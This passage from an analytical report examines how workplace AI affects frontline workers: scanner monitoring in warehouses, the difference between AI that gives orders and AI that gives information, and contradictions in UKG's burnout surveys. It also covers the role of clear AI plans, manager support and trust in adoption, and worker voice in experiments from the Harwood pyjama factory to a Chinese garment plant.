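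Cheon and Erickson interpret the tricks as "work games", an idea from the sociologist Michael Burawoy. In a machine shop in the 1970s, Burawoy and his fellow workers became absorbed in beating their production quotas. The game made dull work bearable, but it also led them to produce more for the company without anyone forcing them to. Similarly, a picker who gets around the scanner gains some control over her day, but she still accepts that the rate is what counts, and most of the tricks keep it high.

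A picker usually has to move real goods to meet her quota, unlike the employees at the medical-device company, who met theirs with queries that served no purpose. Her manager still can't infer from a good rate that the prescribed method works or that the pace is comfortable. If many pickers reach 200 only by departing from the method, raising the target to 220 could be much harder on them than a manager would expect from the records.

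The interviews can't show how common the tricks are, because they covered only 16 volunteers recruited from online forums. People who visit such forums may be unusually frustrated or unusually interested in how the tracking works, and 13 of the 16 were in their twenties. Some workers also went beyond changing how they did the work. One interviewee had friends whom Amazon fired immediately for sitting in the break room while clocked in. It is hard to describe that as a game that benefits both workers and the company.

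Monitoring can also benefit the workers being monitored. Cheon and Erickson cite research in which women doing gig work felt safer because the platform tracked them. A home-care worker who visits strangers alone might reasonably want her employer to know where she is, even if she would resent a timer on each visit.

### Orders and information

In her 1988 book *In the Age of the Smart Machine*, Shoshana Zuboff, a social psychologist at Harvard Business School, wrote that computers can automate a job, taking over what a worker used to do by hand. They can also "informate" it, producing data that help people understand the work. Zuboff studied pulp and paper mills, where workers had judged the process by sight, touch and smell until the mills brought in computers and moved operators to control rooms, where they read figures instead. Those figures could help operators understand the whole mill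 better if management let them interpret the data and act on what they learned.

Amazon's scanners both take over the choice of what to collect next and produce a huge amount of data about the warehouse. One worker with access to such data said it could show that people picking from a particular aisle were 10% slower. A picker who spends her day in that aisle just looks slow to a manager who sees only individual rates. If the pickers knew about the difference, they could ask for a lower target there or suggest moving the stock.

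*The impact of artificial intelligence on skills at work in Denmark* (Holm and Lorenz, 2022) drew a similar distinction in a much larger survey, which Statistics Denmark conducted among employees in spring 2019. It separated people who received automatically generated orders every day (7.9%) from those who used automatically compiled information every day to make decisions or advise customers (12.6%). Machine operators were the most likely to receive orders, and clerks to get information for decisions.

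Employees who took daily orders from AI had less control over their pace than similar employees who didn't, whatever the skill level of their jobs. In mid-skill jobs, such as operating machines, those who took orders from AI also had more monotonous work and learned less. The survey measured autonomy by whether people could change their methods or speed of work. Taking orders from AI was linked to less autonomy only in high-skill jobs, perhaps because people in less skilled jobs already had little.

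AI that supplied information had better results, but mainly for people who already had good jobs. In high-skill work, it was associated with less monotony and more learning, teamwork and responsibility for quality, but also a tighter pace. In mid-skill work, it was associated with more teamwork and rotation between tasks. Holm and Lorenz found few clear differences in low-skill work. They suggest that professionals may use the information to choose their tasks, while workers in low-skill jobs may only be able to choose the order of theirs.

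The survey was conducted only once, so it can't show what the same jobs were like before AI arrived. Employers may find it easiest to automate instructions in jobs that were already fast and repetitive. Holm and Lorenz used a statistical technique whose results suggested that AI had affected the jobs, rather than the jobs affecting where AI was used, but such techniques depend on assumptions about the data. They also defined AI broadly enough to include fairly simple automated systems, and the survey predates chatbots. Still, it covers many occupations and compares people in similar ones, so it is better evidence than a handful of interviews that orders and information from AI have different effects.

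### Who has the final say

Workplaces also differ in how far workers can depart from the software's decisions. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 US workers about the AI they used in healthcare, finance and management. Two were crew members at chains whose software scheduled their work. One said the software was "like a new manager" and that someone now came in once a week to check that staff were following it.

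The other crew member said staff would follow the system for a while after somebody nagged them, then go back to doing what they wanted. He wondered why one colleague always worked at the bar and guessed that speed had something to do with it, but he couldn't find out. An explanation of one day's assignment wouldn't have helped him much, because he objected to the pattern over many shifts. He also missed talking to managers and colleagues, because they had less to discuss once the software had decided who went where.

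Crew members like him can gradually stop following the system between inspections, but an Amazon picker can't because her scanner checks her every few seconds. Workers could therefore react quite differently to equally prescriptive software, depending on how closely their employers enforce it.

There is a case for enforcing the schedule. A supply-chain analyst in the same study complained that people who ignore the system's output cause problems for everyone else. He may well be right, because a crew member who leaves her assigned station sees that her own work is going fine but may not see the queue at the station she left. The crew's complaint can also be fair, since an efficient schedule may still be unjust if it always gives the same person the pleasant station.

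Bank staff had a problem similar to the claims adjusters'. Software approved or refused loans, and staff had to explain the result. One banker said of refused customers, "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me." A loan officer described two friends in very similar circumstances. One got a loan and the other didn't, and he could only apologize to the one who was refused. Lee and colleagues call this a mismatch between accountability and authority, because staff answer for a decision they can neither make nor understand.

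The six doctors in the study were much better placed, because they could overrule the AI. One radiologist said that doctors "make the final call" and that AI was still in the background. His complaint was about the quality of the AI's advice rather than who was in charge. He mainly wanted the software to warn him when it might be unreliable, for example because a scan differed from those it had learned from.

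Lee and colleagues interviewed no nurses, who may have less freedom than doctors to set the software's output aside. A sepsis alert is formally only advice, but a nurse has to check the patient before dismissing it. This may help explain why such alerts increased staff workload in the children's emergency department. In UKG's 2025 survey, 32% of healthcare workers were optimistic about using AI, the lowest share among the seven industries listed, compared with 51% in manufacturing. The healthcare figure covers all workers in the industry together, so it doesn't show whether nurses are less optimistic than doctors.

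The interviews also can't fully separate the effect of the AI's authority from that of the industry. Nearly all the people with the final say were doctors, who would probably have more control over their work than shop workers under any system. But the Danish results show the same pattern across a much wider range of jobs.

### Two surveys a year apart

Frontline workers may have turned sharply against AI between 2025 and 2026, but the questions and samples in UKG's surveys make this much less certain than the results suggest.

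| | 2025 survey | 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Frontline workers | 8,200 in ten countries | About 7,400 in ten countries |
| Executives | None | 1,770 in the US, UK and Australia |
| Frontline workers who feel burned out | 76% | 79% |
| Main result on AI and burnout | 41% of AI users were burned out, compared with 54% of non-users | 49% said AI had increased their workload and burned them out |
| Source of that result | A comparison of two groups of workers | Workers' own opinion of what AI had done to them |

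UKG's 2025 burnout figures are inconsistent. If 41% of AI users and 54% of non-users are burned out, the figure for all workers must lie between the two. With 38% of workers using AI, it would be about 49% (0.38 × 41 + 0.62 × 54), but UKG puts it at 76%. The British figures are inconsistent too. IT Supply Chain's *UKG Study Finds AI Adoption Linked to Reduced Burnout* gives 36% for users and 59% for non-users, but 77% for all frontline workers in the UK. UKG must have used two measures of burnout, one much stricter than the other, and its report doesn't explain the difference.

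Even if the gap of 13 percentage points in burnout between users and non-users is accurate, AI may not have caused it. Employers who provide AI may also have more staff or better equipment, and exhausted workers are less likely to try a new tool. Comparisons between countries give no sign that AI relieves burnout. India had the highest AI use (84%) and the highest burnout (85%), while France had below-average use (28%) and the lowest burnout (61%). National differences in work and pay could easily explain this pattern, just as differences between workers could explain the 13-point gap.

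The figures in UKG's press release compare people who use AI with people who don't. The release's title, *Frontline Workers Who Use AI the Most Are Burned Out the Least*, implies a comparison of heavy and light users, which the figures don't show.

Two news reports disagree about whom the 49% in the 2026 survey describes. *Executives say AI is helping frontline workers. The workers disagree* (Dunham, 2026) applies it to frontline workers overall, while *Gen Z workers ready to quit over AI* (Blake, 2026) applies it only to those who use AI. If only AI users answered the question and they were still 38% of the workforce, the 49% would amount to about 19% of all frontline workers. That share would be higher if AI use had grown since 2025.

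The results from the two years can both be true, because UKG asked a different question each year. A care assistant who uses AI might be less burned out than one who doesn't, because her care home is better staffed. She could still believe that AI has added to her workload. To find out whether workers' experience of AI had worsened, UKG would have to ask the same question in both years, preferably of the same people.

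Overall burnout rose by only three percentage points, from 76% to 79%. AI may have made life worse for many people who were already burned out, but it can't have caused new burnout in close to half the workforce unless other causes eased at the same time.

In 2026, 91% of executives at companies using AI for frontline work thought it made employees' jobs easier, while 65% of frontline workers said it made their jobs harder. At most 35% of the workers can have found their jobs easier, which leaves a gap of at least 56 points. Blake describes the two groups as judging the same uses of AI, but the executives came from three countries and the workers from ten, so an executive in London and a shop assistant in another country were probably thinking of different tools. Differences in the samples could explain part of the gap, though they would have to be very large to explain all of it.

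A Gallup survey suggests some caution about the level of discontent. Dunham cites its finding that 29% of employees in organisations with AI said it had raised expectations of how much they could do in a day. Gallup asked a different question from UKG and included office staff, so its figure doesn't contradict UKG's 49%. But Gallup's sampling is better, and its results suggest that most employees in these organisations have not seen AI raise expectations.

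In the 2026 survey, 58% of Generation Z frontline workers at companies using AI said they planned to quit because AI had made their jobs worse. They are unlikely to all leave. In 2025, only 35% of frontline workers of all ages were actively looking for another job for any reason, and low pay was the main reason people gave for why they would leave. About 79% of the same generation told UKG in 2026 that they wanted to use AI if it helped with real problems at work, so they seem to object more to the AI they have been given than to AI in general.

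UKG sells workforce software, including UKG Advanced Scheduling, which recommends people for each shift according to their availability, skills and compliance with the rules. It can use either survey to promote its products. The 2025 report recommends AI as a remedy for burnout. After the 2026 results, UKG's Jay Henderson told Dunham that companies tend to add AI to existing processes when they should rethink them. His explanation is plausible, since adding an app to an unchanged routine gives staff extra steps and more errors to correct. UKG also has a commercial interest in this explanation, because it sells tools for reorganising work.

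Neither survey separates AI that directs work from AI that provides information. A warehouse picker whose scanner sets her pace and a bank clerk who looks up a policy with a chatbot could both count as AI users. If employers introduced more software that directs work between 2025 and 2026, overall attitudes to AI could have worsened even if workers liked AI assistants as much as before.

### Tools that frontline staff welcome

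Frontline staff have welcomed some AI tools, such as the ambient scribes that draft doctors' notes. These take over a chore, and they suit people who have no time to experiment because they work during consultations that would happen anyway. The doctor can still correct the note, and the software doesn't decide how long to spend with each patient.

That last advantage depends on the employer. If a clinic responded to faster notes by booking three more patients a day, the doctor would have to work faster, and she might come to see the AI scribe much as a warehouse picker sees the scanner.

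Hourly workers are more likely to encounter AI in scheduling. In UKG's 2025 survey, 75% said technology had made it easier to manage their work schedule, with results ranging from 56% in France to 88% in India. The question was about technology in general, so some may have had a shared calendar or group chat in mind rather than AI. Schedules matter a great deal to these workers. Only low pay ranked above the work schedule as a reason to quit, and half found it difficult to change a shift for personal reasons.

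In its press release, UKG also reports that 80% of frontline workers would trust AI to recommend a schedule that suited their preferences, but in the full report this figure covers only those who were excited about AI's potential. If those are the 43% who called themselves optimistic, the 80% comes to about 34% of all frontline workers, and the survey doesn't show what the rest would trust AI to do.

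Scheduling software can help workers or simply impose shifts on them, depending on whose preferences it is set up to meet. A cashier may be available on Saturday night but still want it off. An app that lets her swap the shift with a willing colleague without finding a manager gives her more control over her week. One that fills the rota from everyone's stated availability may leave her working every Saturday. Both may save her manager the same amount of time, so the manager would have good reason to call either a success.

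## Line managers, clear plans and trust

A chief executive can announce an AI strategy to all staff, but workers usually learn from their own manager which tool to use, what they may put into it and who is responsible for its mistakes. The executive's enthusiasm could fail to reach them because they never receive a plan they can use, or because they receive one and don't believe it.

Both problems seem common. In its 2026 survey, BCG found that only 33% of individual contributors thought their leaders communicated clearly about AI, and 28% saw strong alignment between what leaders said and what the organisation did. It is harder to tell whether they are why staff are less enthusiastic than their bosses.

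### Who reports a clear plan

*The Organizational Transmission of AI* (Makridis, 2026) uses Gallup surveys of 33,743 US workers between 2023 and early 2026, many of whom answered more than once. Workers reported whether their organisation had communicated a clear plan or strategy for integrating AI into its business practices. Those who said it had were 27 percentage points more likely to use AI frequently than people of similar age, sex, race and education who said it had not.

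Makridis also adjusted for whether people trusted their leaders, felt respected and had recently received meaningful feedback, among other things. Among workers who answered all these questions, the gap was 27 points with or without the adjustment. So the gap isn't the result of workers who like their employer saying yes to any favourable question.

A bigger problem is that the comparison includes people whose employers have no AI, who would naturally report neither a plan nor much use. It also doesn't adjust for rank or occupation, and senior leaders, who use AI more than their staff, may have written the plan themselves. Kemp reports that in organisations that provide AI, 68% of those who strongly agreed that their organisation had clear AI policies were frequent users, compared with 47% of everyone else. A policy isn't quite the same as a strategy, but this 21-point gap is probably a better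 guide to how much clarity could increase use once the tools are in place.

People who use AI often are also more likely to notice a plan. An accountant who uses the assistant every day will probably read the email about it, while a colleague who never uses it may delete the email. The two would then disagree about whether their employer has a clear plan. Graduates were about 10 percentage points more likely to say their employer had one than people who had never been to college, and Makridis accepts that the answers partly reflect people's own positions.

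Makridis suggests that staff judge whether there is a strategy more from everyday contact with their managers than from formal announcements. Of the six workplace practices in the study, recent meaningful feedback was the best predictor of workers saying their employer had a clear plan. But workers who rated feedback one standard deviation higher were only 4 percentage points more likely to say so. All six practices and personal characteristics together explained about 5% of the variation in answers. Other factors must matter more, and an obvious candidate is whether the employer has a plan.

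### Engagement and burnout

Makridis then tested whether the link between frequent AI use and people's experience of work depended on whether they saw a clear plan. The measure of engagement combined four statements, such as "At work, my opinions seem to count." Each figure in the table is the difference, in standard deviations, between frequent users and people who rarely or never use AI but gave the same answer about the plan.

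| Comparison | Engagement, no clear plan | Engagement, clear plan | Burnout, no clear plan | Burnout, clear plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All workers | −0.01 | +0.20 | +0.12 | +0.04 |
| The same workers over time | +0.01 | +0.08 | +0.05 | 0.00 |
| People who changed employers | 0.00 | +0.15 | +0.27 | +0.04 |

Across all workers, frequent AI users without a clear plan were no more engaged than non-users and somewhat more burned out. Frequent users with a clear plan were 0.20 standard deviations more engaged, enough to move a typical worker from the 50th percentile to the 58th. Makridis writes that a clear plan tends to reverse the links between frequent use and both engagement and burnout. In this comparison, however, a clear plan reduces the extra burnout but doesn't reverse the link.

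The second row compares workers with themselves over time, as Makridis did when studying fear of job loss. It shows whether a worker's engagement rose when she started using AI frequently, and whether it rose more if she saw a clear plan. The extra engagement that comes with a plan is about a third of its size in the first row, but still statistically significant. The difference in burnout is too small to distinguish from zero.

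People who change employers are another test, because their managers, colleagues and AI policies change at once. Suppose a bookkeeper who uses AI every day leaves a firm with no plan for one with a clear plan. If the plan matters, her burnout should fall more than that of a similar bookkeeper who moves between two firms without plans. Gallup's panel doesn't record who people work for, so Makridis assumed that someone had moved if their stated time with their employer dropped by more than a year between surveys. The comparison uses up to two surveys from before the move and up to two from after it.

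Among these workers, frequent AI use without a clear plan was associated with a large increase in burnout. A plan seemed to remove most of that increase, but the comparison uses only about 3,500 survey responses. The estimated reduction is 0.23, with a 95% range from a reduction of 0.53 to an increase of 0.06, so the plan may have made no difference. The results for job satisfaction are similar and just as uncertain.

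Job changers also choose where they go, so someone who leaves a badly run company may find a clear AI plan at the new one along with better pay and a kinder boss. There is therefore fairly good evidence that AI users are more engaged where there is a clear plan, but only weak evidence that the plan protects them from burnout.

A plan may help partly by settling practical matters. When the same workers used AI frequently without a clear plan, they were less likely to agree that they had the materials and equipment they needed. With a plan, they were slightly more likely to agree. A designer who is told to use AI, but not which tool the company will pay for, could well feel badly equipped.

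### Weighing the benefit against the risk

Makridis sets out the argument as a model in which a worker chooses the share of her tasks, *a*, to do with AI. Using AI brings her a benefit, *B*, but experimenting has a personal cost. It takes effort, and an early mistake could count against her. The cost depends on how safe she feels, which the model calls *θ* (theta). In the simplest version, she chooses *a* to make this as large as possible:

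*a* × *B* − *a*² ÷ (2*θ*)

Because the cost depends on the square of *a*, each additional task adds more to it than the one before. She might start with a routine email and only later risk using AI for a tax calculation. Her best choice is *a* = *θ* × *B*, capped at 1, where she uses AI for everything.

The benefit depends on two things the employer controls:

*B* = *α* + *βE* + *γSE*

Here *E* is how well the employer has built the tool into the work, for example through training and redesigned procedures. *S* is 1 if there is a clear plan and 0 if there isn't. The other letters are constants.

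Suppose that for a payroll clerk *α* is 0.1, *β* is 0.2, *γ* is 0.4 and *E* is 0.5. Without a plan, her benefit is 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.2. A clear plan adds 0.4 × 0.5, which brings it to 0.4. If *θ* is 1 when she trusts her manager and 0.5 when she doesn't, she will use AI for these shares of her tasks:

| | No clear plan | Clear plan |
|---|---|---|
| Low trust | 10% | 20% |
| High trust | 20% | 40% |

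The plan adds 10 percentage points if trust is low and 20 if it is high. But in this model, if the employer has done nothing to build the tool into her work, *E* is zero and her benefit is 0.1 with or without a plan.

The model assumes that plans and trust increase AI use, so it can't be evidence that they do. It also assumes that the worker gets the benefit. If her employer keeps the whole gain, as with Grudin's meeting scheduler, *B* could be close to zero for her however well her manager explains the plan. A worker with a quota of 200 queries a month also can't choose *a* freely.

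An experiment supports the idea that workers see a personal risk in using AI. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 US remote workers to sort images with the help of AI recommendations. They could win a contract extension, depending on an evaluator's feedback. When the evaluator could see how much they relied on AI, workers followed its recommendations less often and did worse at the task. They feared that relying heavily on AI would suggest they lacked confidence in their own judgment.

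This fear has some basis, since supervisors in Meyers and colleagues' experiment were much less likely to trust a report if the employee had used AI. It was also hard to remove, as workers in Almog's experiment held back even when the evaluator had been reassured about their strong record. However, they were doing a short job for strangers, so the experiment can't show whether a manager they had known for years could put them at ease.

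There is little direct evidence that trust makes AI more useful. Makridis reports that when frequent users trusted their leaders more, they also rated AI's effect on their productivity much higher, by 0.61 to 0.72 standard deviations. But those estimates come from only 344 and 266 responses. In a comparison between different people, with a larger sample of 2,856, frequent users who trusted their leaders more gave AI almost the same ratings as those who trusted them less. Respondents were rating the effect they expected AI to have, so their answers may reflect hope as much as experience.

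Trust may affect what people use AI for. Among AI users who trusted their leaders, 37% used AI to learn new things, compared with 28% of those with less trust. The two groups were about equally likely to automate basic tasks. This fits the model, since a worker reveals much more about what she doesn't know by asking a chatbot to teach her something than by automating a form.

### Support, training and tools

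Kemp reports that in organisations that provide AI, 78% of employees who strongly agreed that their manager actively supported its use were frequent users, compared with 44% of other employees. This 34-point gap is wider than the one for clear policies. Support for experimenting was associated with a 28-point gap (72% against 44%).

The gap was also wide for how well AI fitted the systems people already used, at 88% against 55%. These two figures probably describe a narrower group than all employees. Only 46% of individual contributors in these organisations use AI frequently, so the share among all employees is probably near 50%. An overall share that low isn't possible if the share is at least 55% among both those who strongly agree and those who don't. Gallup may have left out people who knew too little about the tools to judge the fit.

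Danish workers also used chatbots much more when their employers supported it. According to Humlum and Vestergaard, in late 2024 about 40% of workers whose employers provided no encouragement, tools or training had used a chatbot for their job, compared with 93% of those whose employers provided all three. But even with all three, only 28% used a chatbot every day, compared with 7% of workers with none. Employers who provided all three showed no change in staff numbers or total pay compared with other employers.

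BCG argues that a clear strategy matters more than access to tools. It asked regular AI users whether AI had measurably improved their business:

| | Limited access to tools | Strong access to tools |
|---|---|---|
| Limited strategic clarity | 55% | 60% |
| Strong strategic clarity | 80% | 83% |

Better access is linked to an increase of only 3 to 5 points, and better clarity to one of 23 to 25. If access to tools represents *E* in Makridis's model, clarity should add more where access is strong, but it adds slightly less. However, *E* also covers training and redesigned work, and regular users must all have had some access to AI.

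BCG's respondents judged both the strategy and its results, and about 70% of the regular users in the survey were managers or leaders. A director who helped write the strategy is likely to find it clear and has a motive to believe it worked. BCG also counted a strategy as clear only if it made AI a priority and gave guidance on how to use the time saved. Companies that did both may have been better organised in other ways.

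Training is still lacking. In the same survey, 88% of respondents expected to need major new skills within five years, but only 36% felt properly trained, a share no higher than in 2025. A manager who has had no training can explain the strategy but can't show a clerk how to check an invoice with the tool.

### When leaders' claims outrun practice

Staff may understand a plan and still not believe it. The AI-Driven Enterprise Institute (AIDE), which compares how companies adopt AI, studied Glassdoor reviews by employees of large US companies in the S&P 500 from January 2024 to June 2026 and found 4,278 that discussed AI. According to the trade publication HR Dive, AIDE used patents, job postings and annual reports to compare how much each company talked about AI with how much AI it had put into practice.

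At companies that talked about AI more than they put it into practice, 27.5% of the reviews that discussed AI were negative. The share was 12.6% at companies that did a lot of both, and 7.2% at those that did more than they said. Paul Cheek, AIDE's chief executive, concludes that employees punish "the gap between what leadership says and what employees can actually see", rather than ambition.

AIDE measured the gap from company records, which is an important strength because an angry reviewer couldn't make the employer's claims look emptier than they were. But patents and job postings mainly show whether a company builds AI or hires people who do. Companies that score well on practice may just employ more engineers, who probably write about AI more favourably than claims adjusters do. AIDE warns that it found an association and hasn't shown a cause.

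Like Glassdoor, AIDE found that reviewers who criticised AI rated senior leaders much lower than those who praised it. This gap was wider than for pay, work-life balance or culture.

BCG's survey found a similar pattern. At companies that had only handed out AI tools, 26% of respondents fully trusted what their leaders said about AI, compared with 44% at companies that had redesigned work or built new products around AI. Staff may trust leaders more once they see something change, though more than half of the second group still didn't fully trust what they heard. Sarah Smith, who runs internal communications at Yahoo, told Axios that leaders should say exactly which problems they have solved and which they are still working on. She doesn't think a finished AI strategy is possible yet because the tools change so quickly. If she is right, informed employees have reason to be more suspicious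 of a plan that sounds complete.

### Managers with doubts of their own

Line managers can't pass on enthusiasm they don't feel. Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025) tested how easily managers' support for AI changes in *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*. In November 2025 they recruited about 2,000 people in the US and UK who supervised at least one employee, and randomly assigned each to watch one of three two-minute videos. One summarised research on how AI raises productivity, another covered how it could displace workers, and the third gave neutral facts about AI companies.

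Before the videos, more than 70% of the managers already felt positive about AI, about three-quarters reported moderate or strong support from executives, and only 13% expected AI mainly to displace workers.

Managers who saw the video about displacement were 0.40 standard deviations less willing to adopt AI in their teams, and 0.44 less willing to argue for it in their organisations, than those who saw the neutral video. About two-thirds of them scored below the neutral group's average. The productivity video had no significant effect on average, but it made managers whose teams had rarely used AI more willing to argue for it.

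The managers also scaled back their hiring plans, by about 0.2 standard deviations, so they seem to have become more cautious in general rather than just protective of their staff. Merritt and colleagues estimate that lower expectations of AI's benefits explain about 40% of the fall in planned adoption, and greater concern about its risks another 30%.

Executives usually promote AI by talking about productivity, but this evidence suggests that has little effect on managers who already believe in it. If executives also announce layoffs, they could lose the support of the people who have to carry out the plan. However, the managers answered a paid online survey shortly after watching a video, and nobody checked what they did at work the following week.

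In an earlier Danish experiment, described in *The Adoption of ChatGPT*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2024) told workers how experts had assessed the chatbot. This changed what workers believed but had little effect on whether they used it, according to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Who uses ChatGPT?* (2024). Managers might likewise go back to their previous plans, particularly if their own bosses expect them to.

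### Better managers or happier users?

Suppose an AI assistant works well for a payroll clerk. She feels good about AI in general, so she strongly agrees when Gallup asks whether her manager supports it. A colleague with the same manager, whose assistant keeps getting overtime wrong, does not strongly agree. The survey would then link managers' support with success, even though the manager treated them both the same.

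This problem is worst when both answers are opinions. Kemp reports that employees who strongly agreed that their manager supported AI were 9.3 times as likely to strongly agree that AI had transformed work in their organisation, and 7.8 times as likely to strongly agree that AI gave them more chances to do what they do best. Some people choose the end of the scale more readily than others, which would inflate both figures. A larger sample wouldn't fix this, because everyone in it would have the same reasons to give matching answers, and adjusting for age or education wouldn't fix it either.

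Comparing each worker's answers over time removes the effect of lasting habits, such as always choosing "strongly agree", but a good month at work can still affect the answers. Studying people who change jobs reduces the influence of an old grudge against one boss, though they may be pleased with everything for a while in a new job.

Usage logs don't rely on self-ratings. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) uses them to study tens of thousands of engineers at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. It examines who began using GitHub's Copilot CLI, an AI agent for programmers, in early 2026. Engineers whose direct manager had used the tool in the previous two weeks had 82% higher odds of trying it, and 22% higher odds of using it on at least five of their first 14 days. If 5% of engineers would otherwise have tried it in a given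 week, 82% higher odds would raise that to about 9%.

Colleagues seemed to matter more than the manager. An engineer's odds of trying the tool were 216% higher when more than a quarter of the engineers under their manager's boss had recently used it than when none had. That would raise the same 5% chance to about 14%. A line manager may therefore do as much by letting staff see each other's work as by setting an example.

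According to the logs, the manager used the tool first, and an engineer's opinion of the manager can't bias these records. But both may have tried the tool because it suited their team's project. The researchers compared engineers within the same division and week and accounted for their seniority and previous coding activity, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Engineers are also specialists, and a ward manager who tries a chatbot may have less influence on nurses who have no time to use one.

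Random assignment deals with all these problems, but researchers have so far used it to test only parts of the argument. Almog varied whether an evaluator could see workers' use of AI, and Merritt and colleagues varied what managers heard about it. Neither experiment varied whether teams had a clear plan or a supportive manager. The law-firm study of LawBot came closer, but it compared only two managers and didn't assign them at random.

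## Having a say in which tools are adopted

Voice is workers' influence over decisions about their work, including which tools their employer adopts. Workers can lack a voice in an AI plan even when their manager explains it clearly. Jobs for the Future's *The American Job Quality Study* (2025), a report on a large survey of US workers, counts voice as one of five parts of a good job and explicitly includes influence over how employers introduce technology.

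There are several degrees of voice. Suppose a town library wants software that answers members' emails. The librarians could have any of these:

- Information: the manager tells them what she has bought and when it will start.
- Consultation: she asks for their views before she buys it, but can ignore them.
- A part in the design: they decide with her which emails the software may answer and which it must pass on.
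- A veto: she can't introduce the software unless they agree.

More formal power doesn't always give workers more influence over how a tool works. For example, librarians who only have a veto can block bad software but can't improve it, while those who help design it may never get to ask whether the library needs it.

### The pyjama factory

The best-known experiment on giving workers a say took place in 1947 at the Harwood company's pyjama factory in Marion, Virginia. *Overcoming Resistance to Change* (Coch and French, 1948) compared ways of introducing small changes to people's jobs. Lester Coch was the factory's personnel manager, and John French, a psychologist, had held the job before him. The workers earned piece rates, so they lost money if a new method slowed them down.

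| Group | Say in the change | Output afterwards | Quit within 40 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 pressers | Managers explained the new job and piece rate, then took questions | Fell and hardly recovered | 3 |
| 13 folders | They chose representatives, who helped to design the job and set the rate | Back to the standard rate within two weeks | 0 |
| Two groups, of 8 and 7 | Everyone helped to design the job and set the rate | Recovered within days, then rose about 14% above the old level | 0 |

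Managers later split up the pressers. After two and a half months, they brought 13 of them back together for another new job, and this time let them all help plan it. The pressers quickly reached the expected output, which suggests that their personalities were not the only cause of their earlier trouble.

The groups were very small, however. If three of the 46 workers were going to quit anyway, the chance that all three would be pressers is about 5% (18/46 × 17/45 × 16/44). The pressers also did a different job from the others and already had a reputation for holding down their output. The other groups heard a more vivid case for cutting costs, so the experiment can't separate the effect of taking part from the effect of a better explanation.

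Desmond and Wilson (2018), in *Democracy and worker representation in the management of change*, add the union's side, which most accounts leave out. In 1946 the workers had voted for the International Ladies' Garment Workers' Union, which would negotiate their piece rates. Some months later the experimenters changed those rates. William Gomberg, who ran the union's engineering section, said the union didn't know about the experiment. Alfred Marrow, the factory's owner, agreed that it hadn't been announced but thought the union had probably been told. Some workers also walked out, which Gomberg blamed on growing tension with management and Marrow on a quarrel within the union.

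The workers who took part also depended on managers for information. Coch and French showed them two similar garments and said that the one made in 1946 had sold for twice as much as the one made in 1947. Desmond and Wilson note that US consumer prices rose by 17% between June 1946 and March 1947, and argue that a union official could have challenged the claim. Pyjama prices may have fallen while other prices rose, but these workers had no easy way to check. They could help decide how to do the new job, but not whether the factory should change it or expect more output.

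French and two colleagues later ran a similar experiment in a Norwegian shoe factory, this time with the union's knowledge, and published the results in 1960. Groups that took part in planning the changes produced no more than groups that didn't. One possible reason is that the Norwegian workers mostly decided matters such as who did which task, which affected output less than the decisions at Harwood. Desmond and Wilson suspect that the later studies attracted less attention because they were less successful.

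A much larger experiment in a Chinese clothing factory had a clearer result. *Having a voice in your group* describes how researchers randomly split 65 sewing groups, with 1,752 workers in all, into two sets. Every group already had a 20-minute morning meeting at which the supervisor talked and the workers listened. Once a week for six weeks, a research assistant ran this meeting in 31 groups and asked the workers to discuss how they did their jobs, while the supervisor kept quiet. In the other 34 groups, an assistant only watched the meeting.

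Output, measured by piece-rate earnings, was 10.6% higher in the groups that held discussions, with a likely range of roughly 3% to 19%. The gain lasted nine weeks after the discussions ended. In these groups, 85% of workers stayed at the factory, compared with 77% in the others. The researchers found no evidence that workers had learned new methods or set new goals, and think that speaking up more often may itself have motivated them.

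This is far better evidence than Harwood's that giving workers a say can raise output, because there were many groups and the ones that held discussions were chosen at random. But the workers gained no power over their equipment, pay or targets. The experiment therefore tested the effect of listening to workers, which gives them less influence than helping to choose a tool.

### How much influence workers have and want

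In early 2025 the American Job Quality Study asked more than 18,000 working adults about their influence over new technology. According to Gallup's *Employees With Influence on Tech Adoption Are More Satisfied*, 37% had at least some influence, including 12% who had a lot. A much larger share, 71%, thought that they and their coworkers should have at least some, but only 29% thought they should have a lot.

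Gallup uses the term "voice gap" for the difference between the influence people have and the influence they think they should have. For technology, 55% of employees had a voice gap. This is more than the 34-point difference between 37% and 71% because it also includes people who have some influence but want a lot. The gap was more common for pay (69%) and less common for working conditions (48%).

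The question covered all new technology, including AI, cameras and vehicle trackers. Among workers whose employers used technology to monitor them a lot, 61% wanted more influence than they had, compared with 45% of those whose employers didn't monitor them. A telecoms technician complained that the company sent out a daily report on how hard staff pressed the brake pedal. But monitoring doesn't always cause resentment. An insurance administrator thought it was a good system that her supervisor could see her emails and offered help when a deadline was close.

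Among workers with a lot of influence over technology, 58% were highly satisfied with their jobs, compared with 24% of those who had none. Among people with a voice gap, 28% were highly satisfied, compared with 46% of those whose influence matched what they thought it should be. The second difference is smaller, perhaps because some people have little influence and don't want more.

Influence may not be what makes these workers satisfied, since people with a say over technology often have better jobs in other ways. Suppose 70% of people in good jobs and 20% of people in bad jobs are highly satisfied, however much influence they have. If 76% of workers with a lot of influence had good jobs, but only 8% of those with none did, job quality alone would produce the 58% and 24% satisfaction rates. The two groups' jobs probably don't differ that sharply. Milder differences could still explain much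 of the gap in satisfaction, though the study also links larger voice gaps to lower satisfaction among workers in similar industries and occupations.

Satisfied people may also be more inclined to feel that their employer listens to them, a common problem in research on participation. Earlier reviews cited in *Having a voice in your group* put the correlation between participation and people's behaviour at 0.39 in studies that relied only on workers' own reports, but at 0.12 in studies that used several methods. Squared, these correlations mean that participation accounts for about 15% of the variation in behaviour in the first group of studies and just over 1% in the second.

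The second edition of Gallup's *The American Job Quality Study* (2026) surveyed more than 17,000 workers. Only about four in ten said they had a decent job, as Peck (2026) reported in *A majority of Americans have low-quality jobs*. In *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed*, another article on the study, Jones (2026) found that people who use AI at work are more likely to have a high-quality job already. AI users who are content may therefore be content because of good pay or a kind boss. The study also counts having a say as part of job quality, so the two are partly linked by definition.

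Following the same people over time may provide better evidence. The study behind the Upjohn Institute's *Beyond the paycheck* surveys its respondents again each year, with a third round planned for 2027. Researchers could then check whether people become more satisfied after they gain influence over technology. Even this wouldn't be conclusive, because a promotion can bring both more influence and more money.

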